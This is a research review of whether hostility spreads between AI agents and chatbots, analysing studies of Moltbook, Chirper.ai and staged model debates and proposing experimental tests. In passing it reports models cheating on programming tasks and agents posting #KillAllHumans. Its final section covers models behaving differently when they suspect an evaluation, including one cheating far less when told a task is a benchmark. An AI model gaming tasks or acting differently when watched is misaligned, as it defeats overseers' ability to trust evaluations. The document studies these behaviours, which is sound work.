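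Careful instructions may be enough to keep some models calm, as in the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, but reassurance worked less well on Gemma. When Soligo and colleagues added reassuring words to the user's messages, Gemma's average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies were still highly frustrated. Some models in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* said they were leaving the conversation, but that would stop hostility from carrying into another turn only if the software closed the chat.

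But a calm reply doesn't prove that a hostile message had no effect. In one programming test, Claude cheated 30% of the time normally and every time with "desperate" added, yet its writing showed no clear sign of emotion. In Gemma, the activity of the frustration vector predicted rule-breaking, but the frustration a judge saw in its replies didn't. If a model stayed courteous to an abusive user but did worse work, a toxicity score would not show the decline.

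## Does hostility spread among AI agents?

AI agents write more hostile messages after another agent has been hostile, and a controlled experiment with an older model shows that the first agent's hostility can cause this. Hostile messages also cluster on social networks where agents post freely, but nobody has shown how much of that clustering comes from agents influencing each other. On the best-studied network, most replies to hostile messages are civil.

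### Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which are language models running in software that lets them act without a person approving each step. It opened on 27 January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, while people can only watch.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the first month of Moltbook, when 148,000 agents wrote about a million posts and three million comments. They used a small OpenAI model to look for conflict, meaning confrontational, insulting or offensive language directed at someone else. Disagreement alone didn't count, so conflict here is close to hostility.

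Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, followed Moltbook until 6 May and measured sentiment, which is broader than hostility. A classifier labeled every post and comment as negative, neutral or positive. Its labels matched human labels on 84% of the 300 items that people had also labeled.

The two papers seem to disagree. Feng and colleagues conclude that conflict is contagious among agents, while Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity. Their figures are more alike than their conclusions:

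| Measure | After a civil or neutral message | After a hostile or negative message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in comments, by type of post | 3.6% | 13.7% | 3.8 |
| Conflict in later comments, by type of first comment | 11.1% | 25.9% | 2.3 |
| Negative replies, by type of message answered | 17.4% | 29.7% | 1.7 |

Replies to negative messages on Moltbook were about one and a half times as likely to be negative as comments in general (29.7% versus 19.6%). Ben chaabane and colleagues treat 29.7% as low because it is less than half, but the rate for all comments is a better comparison because negativity can spread without taking over most replies. Few people would call the Twitter news conversations that Saveski and colleagues studied calm, although only 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic.

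Both papers can be right, because hostile and negative messages tend to attract more of the same even though most replies to them are neither hostile nor negative. Under hostile posts, 86% of comments contained no conflict.

Negative sentiment also differs from hostility. If one agent complains that an update deleted its files and another replies that it lost files too, both are being negative, but neither is attacking anyone. A cheerful sarcastic remark could be hostile even if the classifier labels it positive. The 29.7% is therefore not a rate of hostility, and the figures from Feng and colleagues are better evidence on whether insults lead to insults.

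#### Does negativity fade as agents talk?

Agents on Moltbook seem to settle into blandness. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that the share of neutral replies rose from 53% among first replies to 61% among later ones, which they describe as agents dampening emotional extremes.

The share of positive messages fell from 27.7% in first replies to 19.2% in later ones, while the share of negative messages barely changed, from 19.6% to 19.9%. The longer exchanges may have been about different subjects, since most comments never led to one.

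A single negative message still seems to have a short-lived effect. If each reply depended only on the sentiment of the message it answered, then by the paper's figures 29.7% of replies to a negative message would be negative, as would 20.0% of the replies to those replies. After a neutral message, the shares would be 17.4% and 17.9%. The gap shrinks from 12.3 percentage points to 2.1 by the second reply, much as in the calculation based on Twitter threads.

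#### Do agents ignore insults?

Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and when agents did reply, they were usually neutral. Feng and colleagues call this "cold-shouldering" and contrast it with how people behave.

But agents on Moltbook ignore most of what other agents post. About two-thirds of posts had no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. To show that agents avoid hostile comments in particular, researchers would have to compare how often agents answer hostile and civil comments.

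By contrast, Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times the average of 0.43 for neutral posts.

Spam may exaggerate that ratio. According to Feng and colleagues, 57% of posts in the first month were entries in a token-trading scheme, written in a fixed computer format. A sentiment classifier would probably label these neutral, and other agents have little reason to answer them. If half of all neutral posts were such entries and got no comments, negative posts would have only 1.8 times as many comments as the remaining neutral ones. This spam is less likely to explain why positive posts received even fewer comments, 0.38 on average.

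The archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used also seems to be missing many comments. It contains 1.5 million from more than three months, whereas Feng and colleagues, who merged ten collections, had twice as many from the first month alone. The missing comments could distort the ratio if they are more common on some kinds of post than on others.

#### What happens when researchers shuffle the data?

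Ben Chaabane and colleagues also tested whether a reply's negativity depends on the message it answers. When they matched replies with messages at random, the share of replies to negative messages that were also negative fell from 29.7% to 19.7%, almost exactly the share of negative comments overall.

The link between a message and its reply is therefore not a coincidence. But random matching separates a reply from its topic as well as from the message it answered, so a reply to a complaint about lost files may end up under a poem. Swapping replies only between messages under the same post would be more informative. If the share then stayed near 29.7%, agents might simply be reacting to the same subject.

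Shuffling the days on which comments appeared left the figure at exactly 29.67%. It could not have changed, because the calculation uses pairs of messages and ignores their dates. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that every disruption, including shuffling the time order, changed at least one measure.

When the researchers removed the most active tenth of agents, the figure fell to 23.5%. The removed agents may have been especially inclined to answer negativity with negativity, or negative about everything.

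The paper finds little sign that negativity spreads from one day to the next, but its test can't show whether it does. The average sentiment of a day's posts had a correlation of 0.55 with that of the same day's comments and 0.54 with that of the next day's comments. The researchers looked for a stronger correlation with the next day and didn't find one. But an influence that faded overnight would make the next-day correlation weaker, so the lack of a stronger one isn't evidence against spread. The high next-day correlation isn't evidence for spread either, because a slow change in what agents talk about could keep both correlations high.

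The network also did not recover quickly from its most negative days. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts averaged −0.079 on those days and −0.071 three days later, which is less than a tenth of the way back to the average of 0.011 for the whole period. The paper counts this as partial support for quick recovery, but that reading is too favorable for such a small change.

#### Influence or a shared subject?

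Neither team randomly assigned agents to see hostile messages, so shared provocation could explain much of the clustering. If agents never influenced each other, and threads' rates of conflict averaged 13% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the rule for threads with different rates implies that a comment would be hostile 26% of the time after a hostile one and 11% after a civil one. Feng and colleagues report almost exactly these figures for first comments.

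The threads in that comparison were also unusual, because each needed at least two comments to be included. Agents, like people, may talk longest about the subjects that divide them, which may be why conflict was common in these threads even after a civil first comment (11.1%, compared with 3.6% after a civil post).

People also influence what happens on Moltbook. They can't post there as themselves, but they set up the agents and can tell them what to do. Li (2026), cited by Feng and colleagues, separated human-influenced activity from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the network's viral events. If one person tells several agents to attack the same post, it will look like hostility spreading between machines.

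### Do toxic agents find each other on Chirper.ai?

Chirper.ai is an older network for agents, launched in 2023 and modelled on X. A person describes an agent's personality, and the agent then posts and follows others by itself. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed seven million posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024.

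They found that 31% of agents had posted something with a toxicity score above 0.5, close to the one-third of Reddit accounts that Lee and colleagues found with the same cutoff. But toxic agents clustered together less than toxic people do, as measured by assortativity. Assortativity is 0 when toxic accounts follow each other no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when toxic and non-toxic accounts follow only their own kind.

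| Accounts counted as toxic | Chirper.ai | Twitter, midterm elections | Twitter, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.228 |

This suggests that selection is weaker among agents, meaning that hostile agents seek each other out less than hostile people do. It also gives no sign that agents strongly influence each other, because hostility that spread along follower ties would make connected agents more alike.

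However, whom an agent follows may have little to do with what it reads. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied about 75,000 Chirper.ai agents and found no meaningful link between whom an agent followed and whose posts it liked or commented on. If agents mostly see posts by accounts they don't follow, hostility could spread widely without showing up in the follower network.

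Hashemi and Macy report that the longer agents were connected to other accounts, the more similar their posts became to those accounts' posts. But agents could grow more alike because they all drift towards the same style. Over the same period, their posts also became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written. The researchers call their work descriptive rather than causal.

Many of the toxic posts weren't about other agents. Humans were one of the main themes, and posts about them often used the hashtag #KillAllHumans. Such posts are hostile, but an agent that writes one isn't retaliating against another agent.

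#### Does repeated exposure make agents more toxic?

Coppolillo and colleagues compared each comment with the post it answered and found that toxic comments were more likely under toxic posts. They also concluded that repeated exposure makes agents more likely to respond toxically, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

The paper plots the chance that an agent had written a toxic comment against the number of posts it had answered. This chance is cumulative, so it has to rise. The paper defines toxic content as the top 10% of scores. If each of an agent's comments had a 10% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent had read, it would have a 65% chance of writing at least one toxic comment in its first ten and a 99% chance in its first fifty. Its curve would climb steeply even though its behaviour never changed.

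The same problem affects the finding that the number of toxic posts an agent had commented on predicted, with 87% accuracy, whether it ever wrote a toxic comment. Busy agents comment on more toxic posts and also have more chances to write something toxic. The study also counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent had commented on it. Agents prone to quarrelling may choose toxic posts to comment on, so the result could reflect selection rather than the spread of hostility.

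The paper also divides agents into those that react to toxicity and those that produce it spontaneously. It bases this division on a correlation of −0.81 between the share of toxic posts that an agent answered with a toxic comment and the share of the agent's toxic comments that answered non-toxic posts. These rates are partly opposites by definition, because an agent whose toxic comments all answer non-toxic posts must score zero on the first and 100% on the second.

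Some agents may have been toxic because people had told them to be. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the descriptions of agents that had been toxic under both kinds of post, and it classified about 68% as containing no such instruction. But the check was for things like hate speech, conspiracy theories and sexual content. A description of a sour critic who mocks everyone might pass it and still produce an agent that is rude from its first comment. More than four-fifths of the content also came from two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model called Nous-Capybara.

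### Staged quarrels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting the quarrel themselves. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models debate for 16 turns after an opening insult in Bangla. They ran 3,110 of these debates with five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The debates usually stayed calm, with an average escalation score of 1.04 out of 5, and models introduced new insults in only 0.68% of them. The side cast as the aggressor backed down first in 86.7% of debates and the other side in 12.8%. Habib and colleagues conclude that training makes a model apologize when it is accused, while a model cast as the victim is free to continue.

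The order of speaking could produce the same result, because the aggressor also opened the debate. If each side had an 85% chance of backing down every time it spoke, the side that spoke first would back down first in 1/(2 − 0.85), or 87%, of debates, just because it gets the first chance.

It's also unclear whether the models were told which role they had. The main text says that the opening turn framed one side as the aggressor, but an appendix says that each model was told that the *other* had insulted it. The debate prompt printed in the paper mentions neither role. It gives the insult, describes the model as an outspoken and strong-willed debater, and asks what it has to say. If both sides received the same prompt, guilt probably doesn't explain the difference.

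The opening word mattered far more than the choice of model. All five models had nearly the same average escalation, but four of the opening insults, including a slur against Hindus, produced the maximum score of 5 in all 60 of their debates. Without those four, the average would have been about 0.7. The paper describes these debates as loops of moralizing or refusal, so even a score of 5 doesn't mean the models traded abuse.

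#### What does incivility cost?

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) told one of two debating models to be toxic and counted the turns before the pair agreed. They ran up to 1,000 debates for each model at each level of toxicity. The table gives the increase in turns over debates with no toxicity.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 25% | — |
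| GPT-OSS 120B | 42% | 63% | 74% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 83% | 58% | 143% |

Llama's refusals left too few heavily toxic debates to analyse. The researchers suggest that toxicity affects larger models less, but three models from three companies are too few to show that size explains the difference. Moderate toxicity also slowed the smallest model slightly less than the mid-sized one.

These debates show that hostility can make debates longer, but not that it spreads. The study measured how long debates lasted and who won, but not whether the civil model became hostile too. A model playing a toxic character may also be slower to concede, which would lengthen the debate even if its insults had no effect on the other side. The toxic side did win more often than the civil one.

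Speaking order also affected who won here. The model that spoke first won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. Researchers studying how models respond to an insult therefore need to vary who speaks first independently of who is hostile.

### When researchers control the first hostile reply

The clearest evidence that hostility can spread between agents comes from Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They had copies of GPT-4o mini discuss each of 200 non-toxic posts from a Reddit politics forum twice. They told the first agent to reply with hostility in one discussion and constructively in the other. The later agents had the same instructions in both discussions, which told them to act as an engaged user and didn't mention hostility.

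Everything else stayed the same, including the post, the order of replies and the random seed, so any difference between the two versions must come from the first agent's behaviour. The table gives the average toxicity score of the *other* agents' messages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shape of the discussion | Neutral agent | Hostile agent, one reply | Hostile agent, several replies |
|---|---|---|---|
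| Single chain of replies | 0.001 | 0.269 | — |
| Branching tree | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.226 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.156 |
| Five replies to each message | <0.001 | 0.025 | 0.061 |

Hostility spread in every kind of discussion, but far less in those with many branches. One hostile message is a small part of what agents read in a busy discussion, and many agents are answering someone else. The spread increased again when the hostile agent wrote several replies.

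Individual messages varied widely around the averages. In the chains, one in twenty of the later messages scored above 0.93, which is openly abusive, while many others were harmless. A minority of agents became very rude, rather than the typical agent becoming slightly rude.

Hostility lasted longer when agents could see the whole discussion. The last message in the chain then had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.02 when agents saw only the message they were answering. Hostility seems to last longer when the hostile message stays in the context window than when it has to pass from one reply to the next.

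Rewriting toxic messages before other agents could read them also reduced later toxicity. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, where agents also kept summaries of the discussion, the hostile first reply raised later toxicity by 0.13. Rewriting cut this increase to 0.03, while training the model to prefer calmer replies cut it only to 0.06.

Both models in the experiment are small and old, and newer ones may be less likely to pick up hostility. The models were also told to act as users in a Reddit-style discussion, so they may have been predicting what an angry Reddit user would write, as ChatGPT did for the drivers in the car park. Toxicity scores don't measure who a comment is aimed at, so they can't show whether the later agents were attacking the hostile agent, each other or the politicians in the post.

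## What tests could tell the mechanisms apart?

Making one GPT-4o mini agent hostile was enough to make later agents ruder, but that experiment couldn't show why. They may have been hitting back, following the first agent's lead or just continuing the text in front of them. To find out, researchers have to keep the hostility the same and change one other thing, such as whom the insult is aimed at or who speaks next. Seven designs of this kind could work with both people and models. Some already exist, though often for purposes other than studying hostility:

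| What changes | With people | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failure, crossed with hostile comments | The quiz experiment | Proposal |
| Target of the insult | Partly, in studies of witnesses | Proposal |
| A polite newcomer speaks next | Partly, in studies of rudeness passed to a third person | Proposal |
| Neutral turns, a pause or a fresh start | Proposal | For frustration only |
| Own earlier replies made civil | Proposal | For task scores and role play |
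| Answering as oneself or for a character | Proposal | Each half in separate studies |
| Live conversation or replay | Each half in separate studies | For task scores |

### Failure before a hostile discussion

Cheng and colleagues crossed a hard or easy quiz with hostile or harmless comments, so they could estimate the effects of mood and context in one experiment. Participants who had failed the quiz read comments by others who had failed it, so a repeat should show everyone only comments that the researchers have prepared. It would also need many more participants to show whether a bad mood makes people easier to provoke. In the original, hostile comments raised trolling by 12 percentage points after the easy quiz and 19 after the hard one. If the 7-point difference is real, detecting it would take about 1,500 people in each of the four conditions, nine times as many as the original had.

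A model could take the same test. It would first work on easy or impossible puzzles, with neutral feedback, and then comment on the article. But failing would also leave wrong answers and perhaps apologies in the conversation, and that text could affect the model's comment without anything like a mood. Researchers could check this by giving some copies of the model a transcript of another model failing. If the transcript has the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the model itself having failed.

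### The same insult with different targets

One test would keep the wording of an insult the same and vary who says it and to whom. Carla could write "You're an idiot who can't read a map" to Ben, write it to Dev while Ben looks on, or tell Ben that a stranger shouted it at her that morning. Ben then replies to Carla. If he is ruder only when he was the target, payback is the likely cause. If he is inferring norms, he should also be ruder after seeing her insult Dev, because both insults show what people get away with on the site. The stranger's remark shouldn't have this effect because it wasn't made on the site. A model that continues the tone of a conversation might be ruder in all three cases, since the same words are in its context window each time.

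Ben might also be rude to Carla because he is taking Dev's side, as the witnesses did in the workplace experiment by Reich and Hershcovis. Researchers can test this by having Ben write to Dev as well, since Ben would have no reason to be rude to Dev if he were defending him.

### A newcomer, a pause or a fresh start

Suppose Ben has insulted an office assistant in four messages. The fifth message politely asks the assistant to check the totals on page two, and it comes either from Ben or from Dev, who says he has taken over the job. Payback predicts a rude answer only for Ben. Ben's message should also open with a remark as long as Dev's introduction, such as "I'm back from lunch." Otherwise, the assistant might be politer to Dev only because his introduction interrupted the quarrel.

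Researchers could run the same test on people by having them chat with a customer who then hands over to a colleague. The test separates payback from the other mechanisms, most of which predict some rudeness to the colleague, but it can't separate those other mechanisms from each other.

A break in the conversation can help tell some of the mechanisms apart. With people, researchers could randomly assign a wait of a minute, an hour or a day before the next exchange, since a bad mood should fade over that time and a norm shouldn't. A wait doesn't affect a model unless the software adds the time to the text, so researchers could add neutral turns instead. In the experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues, one neutral message almost eliminated the frustration in Gemma's replies. Repeating the test with insults would show whether rudeness disappears as easily.

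Starting a fresh context window removes the quarrel, so the model's rudeness should return to its usual level whatever the mechanism. Any extra rudeness that remains must come from outside the conversation, such as from a memory feature.

A more informative test would give the model a fresh context window with only a one-line summary that Ben had insulted it four times. The model would then have a reason to retaliate but no hostile wording to continue. If it answered Ben curtly but not Dev, that would be good evidence of something like a grudge.

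### Rewriting the model's earlier replies

By the fifth turn of a quarrel, a model's context window may contain its own rude replies as well as the user's insults. Researchers can test how much those replies affect the model's next one by rewriting them as civil, leaving the user's turns unchanged, and having the model generate its next reply.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to study how well models do tasks. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

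That small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required the model to call software functions but fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, presumably because the replacement also deleted useful code. In a study of hostility, replacing a rude but helpful reply with "Acknowledged" would remove the help along with the rudeness, so a better edit would change only the tone.

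Li and colleagues also used a control that a hostility study should copy. To check whether shorter conversations explained the improvement, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations they tested this way, the improvement was almost the same (0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version).

The other control was to rerun some conversations without editing them. This matters when researchers select conversations that went badly, because some would go better the next time anyway. Suppose a model is rude in 5% of its replies at random. If a researcher collects the rude replies, edits the earlier turns and reruns the conversations, 95% of the new replies will be civil, even though the editing did nothing. In a test on 40 conversations with one model, Li and colleagues changed one earlier reply at a time, and editing still improved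 scores by 0.08 more than an unedited rerun.

A character's earlier turns also affect what a role-playing chatbot writes next. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real conversations, kept the user's turns and the plot, and rewrote the character's turns to be better or worse. Four models then continued the stories. Better histories raised the quality of their continuations by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. Rude histories might have a larger or smaller effect than badly written ones.

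Researchers studying hostility should choose user messages that don't refer to the model's rudeness. If the user writes "don't you dare call me stupid" after a reply that is now polite, the mismatch could affect the model's answer.

Experimenters can have a person or a model take over a chat from a colleague whose earlier messages were either rude or civil, since they cannot rewrite what a person remembers saying. This tests whether earlier rudeness on one's own side of a conversation encourages more, though people may feel less committed to a colleague's tone than to their own.

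### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows what the mechanisms predict for these tests. Tone continuation is a model's tendency to carry on in the style of the text before it.

| | Insult with different targets | Polite newcomer | Break | Own replies made civil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payback | Ruder only as the target | No change | Can outlast it | Little change |
| Norm inference | Ruder as target or witness, not after a quotation | Ruder | Lasts until others behave differently | Slightly milder |
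| Mood carry-over, or a lasting state in a model | Rudest as the target | Ruder | Fades with time in people; outlasts neutral turns in a model | Little change, if the insults caused it |
| Tone continuation | Ruder in all three cases | Ruder | Fades as civil text builds up; a pause does nothing | Much milder |
| Persona drift | Little effect from one insult | Ruder, if the model has drifted towards a rude character | Ordinary requests can reverse it; a pause does nothing | Milder |

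No single column identifies every mechanism, so the tests work best in combination. Suppose researchers run the office-assistant test 1,000 times in each of four versions. The last message is always the polite request about page two. These invented figures are the shares of rude answers:

| Assistant's earlier replies | Request from Ben | Request from Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Left rude | 20% | 14% |
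| Rewritten as civil | 11% | 5% |

After an entirely civil conversation, the assistant is rude 2% of the time to either of them.

Ben gets 6 percentage points more rudeness than Dev in both rows, as payback predicts. Rewriting the assistant's earlier replies removes 9 points in both columns, so the assistant's own words matter too, through tone continuation or persona drift. After the rewrite, Dev's rate is still 5%, 3 points above the usual 2%. Dev has insulted nobody and the assistant's earlier replies now look civil, so the extra 3 points must come from Ben's insults in the text. The assistant may have inferred from them that rudeness is normal in this office, or it may be continuing their tone.

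Researchers could separate those two explanations by rewriting Ben's insults as quotations from an email he received. If Dev's figure stayed at 5%, hostile wording alone could produce the effect. If it fell to 2%, the assistant would be distinguishing between people who insult others in the conversation and people who report insults from elsewhere.

Researchers need to examine the model's internal state to separate tone continuation from persona drift. At every turn of a conversation, Lu and colleagues measured how far the model had drifted along the axis between the assistant and other characters. If rewriting the replies made the assistant more polite without changing its position on that axis, drift would be a poor explanation.

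Even with 1,000 conversations per version, the 6-point gap in the top row has a margin of error of about 3 points. The two gaps are equal in this example, but payback could still be 4 points stronger in one row than in the other.

### Answering as oneself or for a character

ChatGPT wrote insults when it guessed what angry drivers would say, while models speaking for themselves mostly objected to abuse or withdrew. The models and quarrels differed, so the instruction to predict or to reply may not explain the difference. A direct test would give one model the same transcript twice, asking it once to reply as itself and once to predict what the person in its place would most plausibly say.

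The quarrel has to make sense for both a person and a model. A dispute over a parking space wouldn't suit a model, but a model could plausibly work on a help desk and receive insults about a late refund. If the model is rude only when asked to predict a human employee's reply, it has learned how people retaliate without adopting the habit. If it also becomes ruder as the customer does when asked to reply as itself, the claim that models retaliate would be much stronger.

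People could follow the same two instructions. Their predictions would probably be ruder than their own replies, since most people think they behave better than average. The test should therefore compare the model's predictions with people's predictions, and its replies with people's replies. The parking study compared a model's predictions with what people had said.

### Live conversations and replays

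*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn tests, uses "interactive" only for live tests. The difference between live tests and replays is especially important in hostility research because a quarrel depends on how both sides react.

Suppose a model returns half of any extra hostility it receives, and the user returns 80% of what the model sends back. After one round, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the extra hostility remains, so the quarrel dies down. If the user instead returns 2.2 times what the model sends, the product is 1.1 and the quarrel grows, even though the model is always milder than the message it answers. A replay can measure how much hostility the model returns, but only a live test can measure how much the user returns, so a model may look restrained in a replay and still help to sustain a quarrel.

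For ordinary tasks, live and scripted tests often agree. *TurnFlow* (2026) compared four versions of a test on the same 200 cases. Models passed 36.5% of cases with a live simulated user and 35.0% in a replay, a difference of three cases. They passed 32.5% when they wrote only the last reply in a ready-made conversation and 43.5% when a fixed template supplied the user's information. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), scripted and live scores were also generally close. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and all four favoured the live version.

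That agreement may not extend to hostility. A user who needs a refund will give the order number whatever the assistant's tone, but may well insult it only if it has been curt. The choice of transcript matters too. *TurnFlow* found large effects in both directions when one model took over a conversation from another, so a transcript of a user arguing with a rude model would be a poor test of a polite one.

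The order of turns needs a separate control, because the later messages were also the more hostile ones in both the parking study and the test of repeated abuse. Researchers could shuffle the earlier insults and keep the last message the same. If the order makes no difference to the reply, the model isn't responding to the escalation itself. They could also vary the number of insults before the last message to see whether hostility accumulates. Shuffling a transcript before the model reads it can change the reply, whereas Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled Moltbook data after the agents had written it.

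### How many conversations does a test need?

The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the true effect is as large as the researchers assume, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5% two-sided test, the number needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of hostility in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

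In the quiz experiment, hostile comments raised trolling from 35% to 47% among people who had taken the easy quiz. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 260 people per group. The original had about 170 per condition, so a repeat of the same size would miss a real 12-point difference 30% to 40% of the time.

Hostility between users and chatbots is much rarer. Zeng and colleagues estimated that under 1% of user messages mistreated the assistant, and well-trained models probably insult users less often. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%, researchers need 7.85 × 0.0149 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 conversations per group. If both rates are ten times lower, they need about 47,000. At the $2 that Cheng and colleagues paid each participant, two groups of 260 people would cost about $1,000 and two groups of 4,700 about $19,000.

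These figures assume independent observations, but people who read each other's comments tend to become more alike. If people comment in groups of 21 and the correlation within each group is just 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 times as many people.

Conversations with a model are easy to generate, but running one scenario 4,700 times mostly shows how the model behaves in that scenario. Researchers should use many scenarios and include each one in both groups, so that differences between scenarios mostly cancel out. They should also run each version several times. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edits with the randomness in the model's word choice set to zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect on the score in all three runs.

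When a model is rarely rude, researchers can still compare how likely it is to write a particular insulting reply and a particular civil one. They can do this even if it almost never writes either, as long as they can read the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Li and colleagues tried a similar measure with successful and failed answers, but the results were inconsistent. A model can also be rude in many ways, so a change in the probability of one insult may not reflect its behaviour in general.

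### Scoring the replies

Rare hostility is also hard to study because even a low rate of false positives can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the true rates are 0.5% and 1%, and a classifier catches 70% of hostile replies but wrongly flags 1% of civil ones. It will report about 1.3% and 1.7%. Detecting that smaller gap takes nearly 20,000 conversations per group, compared with 4,700 for a perfect classifier. Real detectors can be much worse. When Zeng and colleagues checked the replies their word list had flagged, only 30% were real insults aimed at the assistant.

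A larger sample won't help if the classifier misses sarcasm. If a model answers civil users plainly and hostile users with sarcasm, that classifier will find no difference between the replies. This could well happen, since ChatGPT was often sarcastic in the parking study.

The best safeguard is to have people code a random sample of replies from every condition, including replies the classifier labeled civil. The coders need to see the message being answered, because sarcasm often depends on it, but they shouldn't know what the researchers changed. They should also record whom each hostile remark is aimed at, because the tests of payback don't work without it. In the test with different targets, they have to watch for replies that repeat Carla's insult only to object to it.

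### Can a simulated user lose its temper?

The language models that play users in live tests are usually much too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators as they brought the same problems to a customer service agent. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resembling people, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. People accused the agent more often, with remarks like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to try another approach politely. The people were role-playing, so customers with their own money at stake may be angrier.

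Other studies agree. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users hedged more and avoided confrontation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) counted words such as "please" and "thank you", and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested whether giving simulators more varied personalities would help:

| Study | Simulated users | Politeness rate, simulated | Politeness rate, people |
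|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* | GPT-4o | 49% | 15% |
| *Lost in Simulation* | Standard simulator | 39% | 20% |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Standard simulator | 50% | 15% |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Varied personalities | 14% | 15% |

The varied personalities almost eliminated the difference in average politeness between simulated users and people. But the rudest people matter most in a study of hostility, and the averages can match even if no simulated user is as rude as they are. The simulated and human distributions of politeness overlapped by 69%, so their spread still differed. Averaged over 19 features, the overlap was 79%, compared with 56% for the standard simulator.

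Simple instructions are less reliable. *Lost in Simulation* reports that telling simulators to be less polite partly helped. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator more humanlike in some ways, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

Training on one person's messages seems to work better. Zhu and colleagues built a separate simulator for each of five volunteers from their chats with fictional characters, using about 1,000 messages per person. A judge model then had to pick the real message from pairs of one real and one simulated message. It chose the simulated one 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When an ordinary model was instructed to play the user, the judge chose its messages 18% of the time. The trained simulators could also leave the conversation, as angry users do. To study hostility, researchers would have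 to train simulators on messages from people who lose their temper, then check whether the simulators turn hostile and leave at the same points as people whose messages weren't used in training.

Until then, a live test with a simulated user can show how a model reacts but not how a quarrel develops. If researchers instruct the simulated user to get angrier whenever the model ignores its feelings, they have set the user's share of the escalation themselves. If they make the simulated user patient instead, most quarrels will die down. A sensible compromise is to compare models on a large scale with simulators, then repeat a smaller set of conversations with people who have agreed to take part.

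### What if the model suspects a test?

People behave differently when they know what an experiment is about, so researchers often hide its purpose. Cheng and colleagues told participants that they were testing a way of ranking comments, and explained the real purpose afterwards. A model can also behave differently if a conversation looks like a test, for example because the user delivers four carefully graded insults about a spreadsheet.

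A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may affect its behavior more than whether it suspects it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

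An informal experiment found a larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and tried only this line, which had been the most revealing prompt change in an earlier post. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the line also hinted at what the test measured.

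The problem seems to be growing. In 43% of transcripts from an Anthropic audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked a choice it made to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might be unusually patient if it expects a test of politeness, or unusually blunt if it expects a test of assertiveness.

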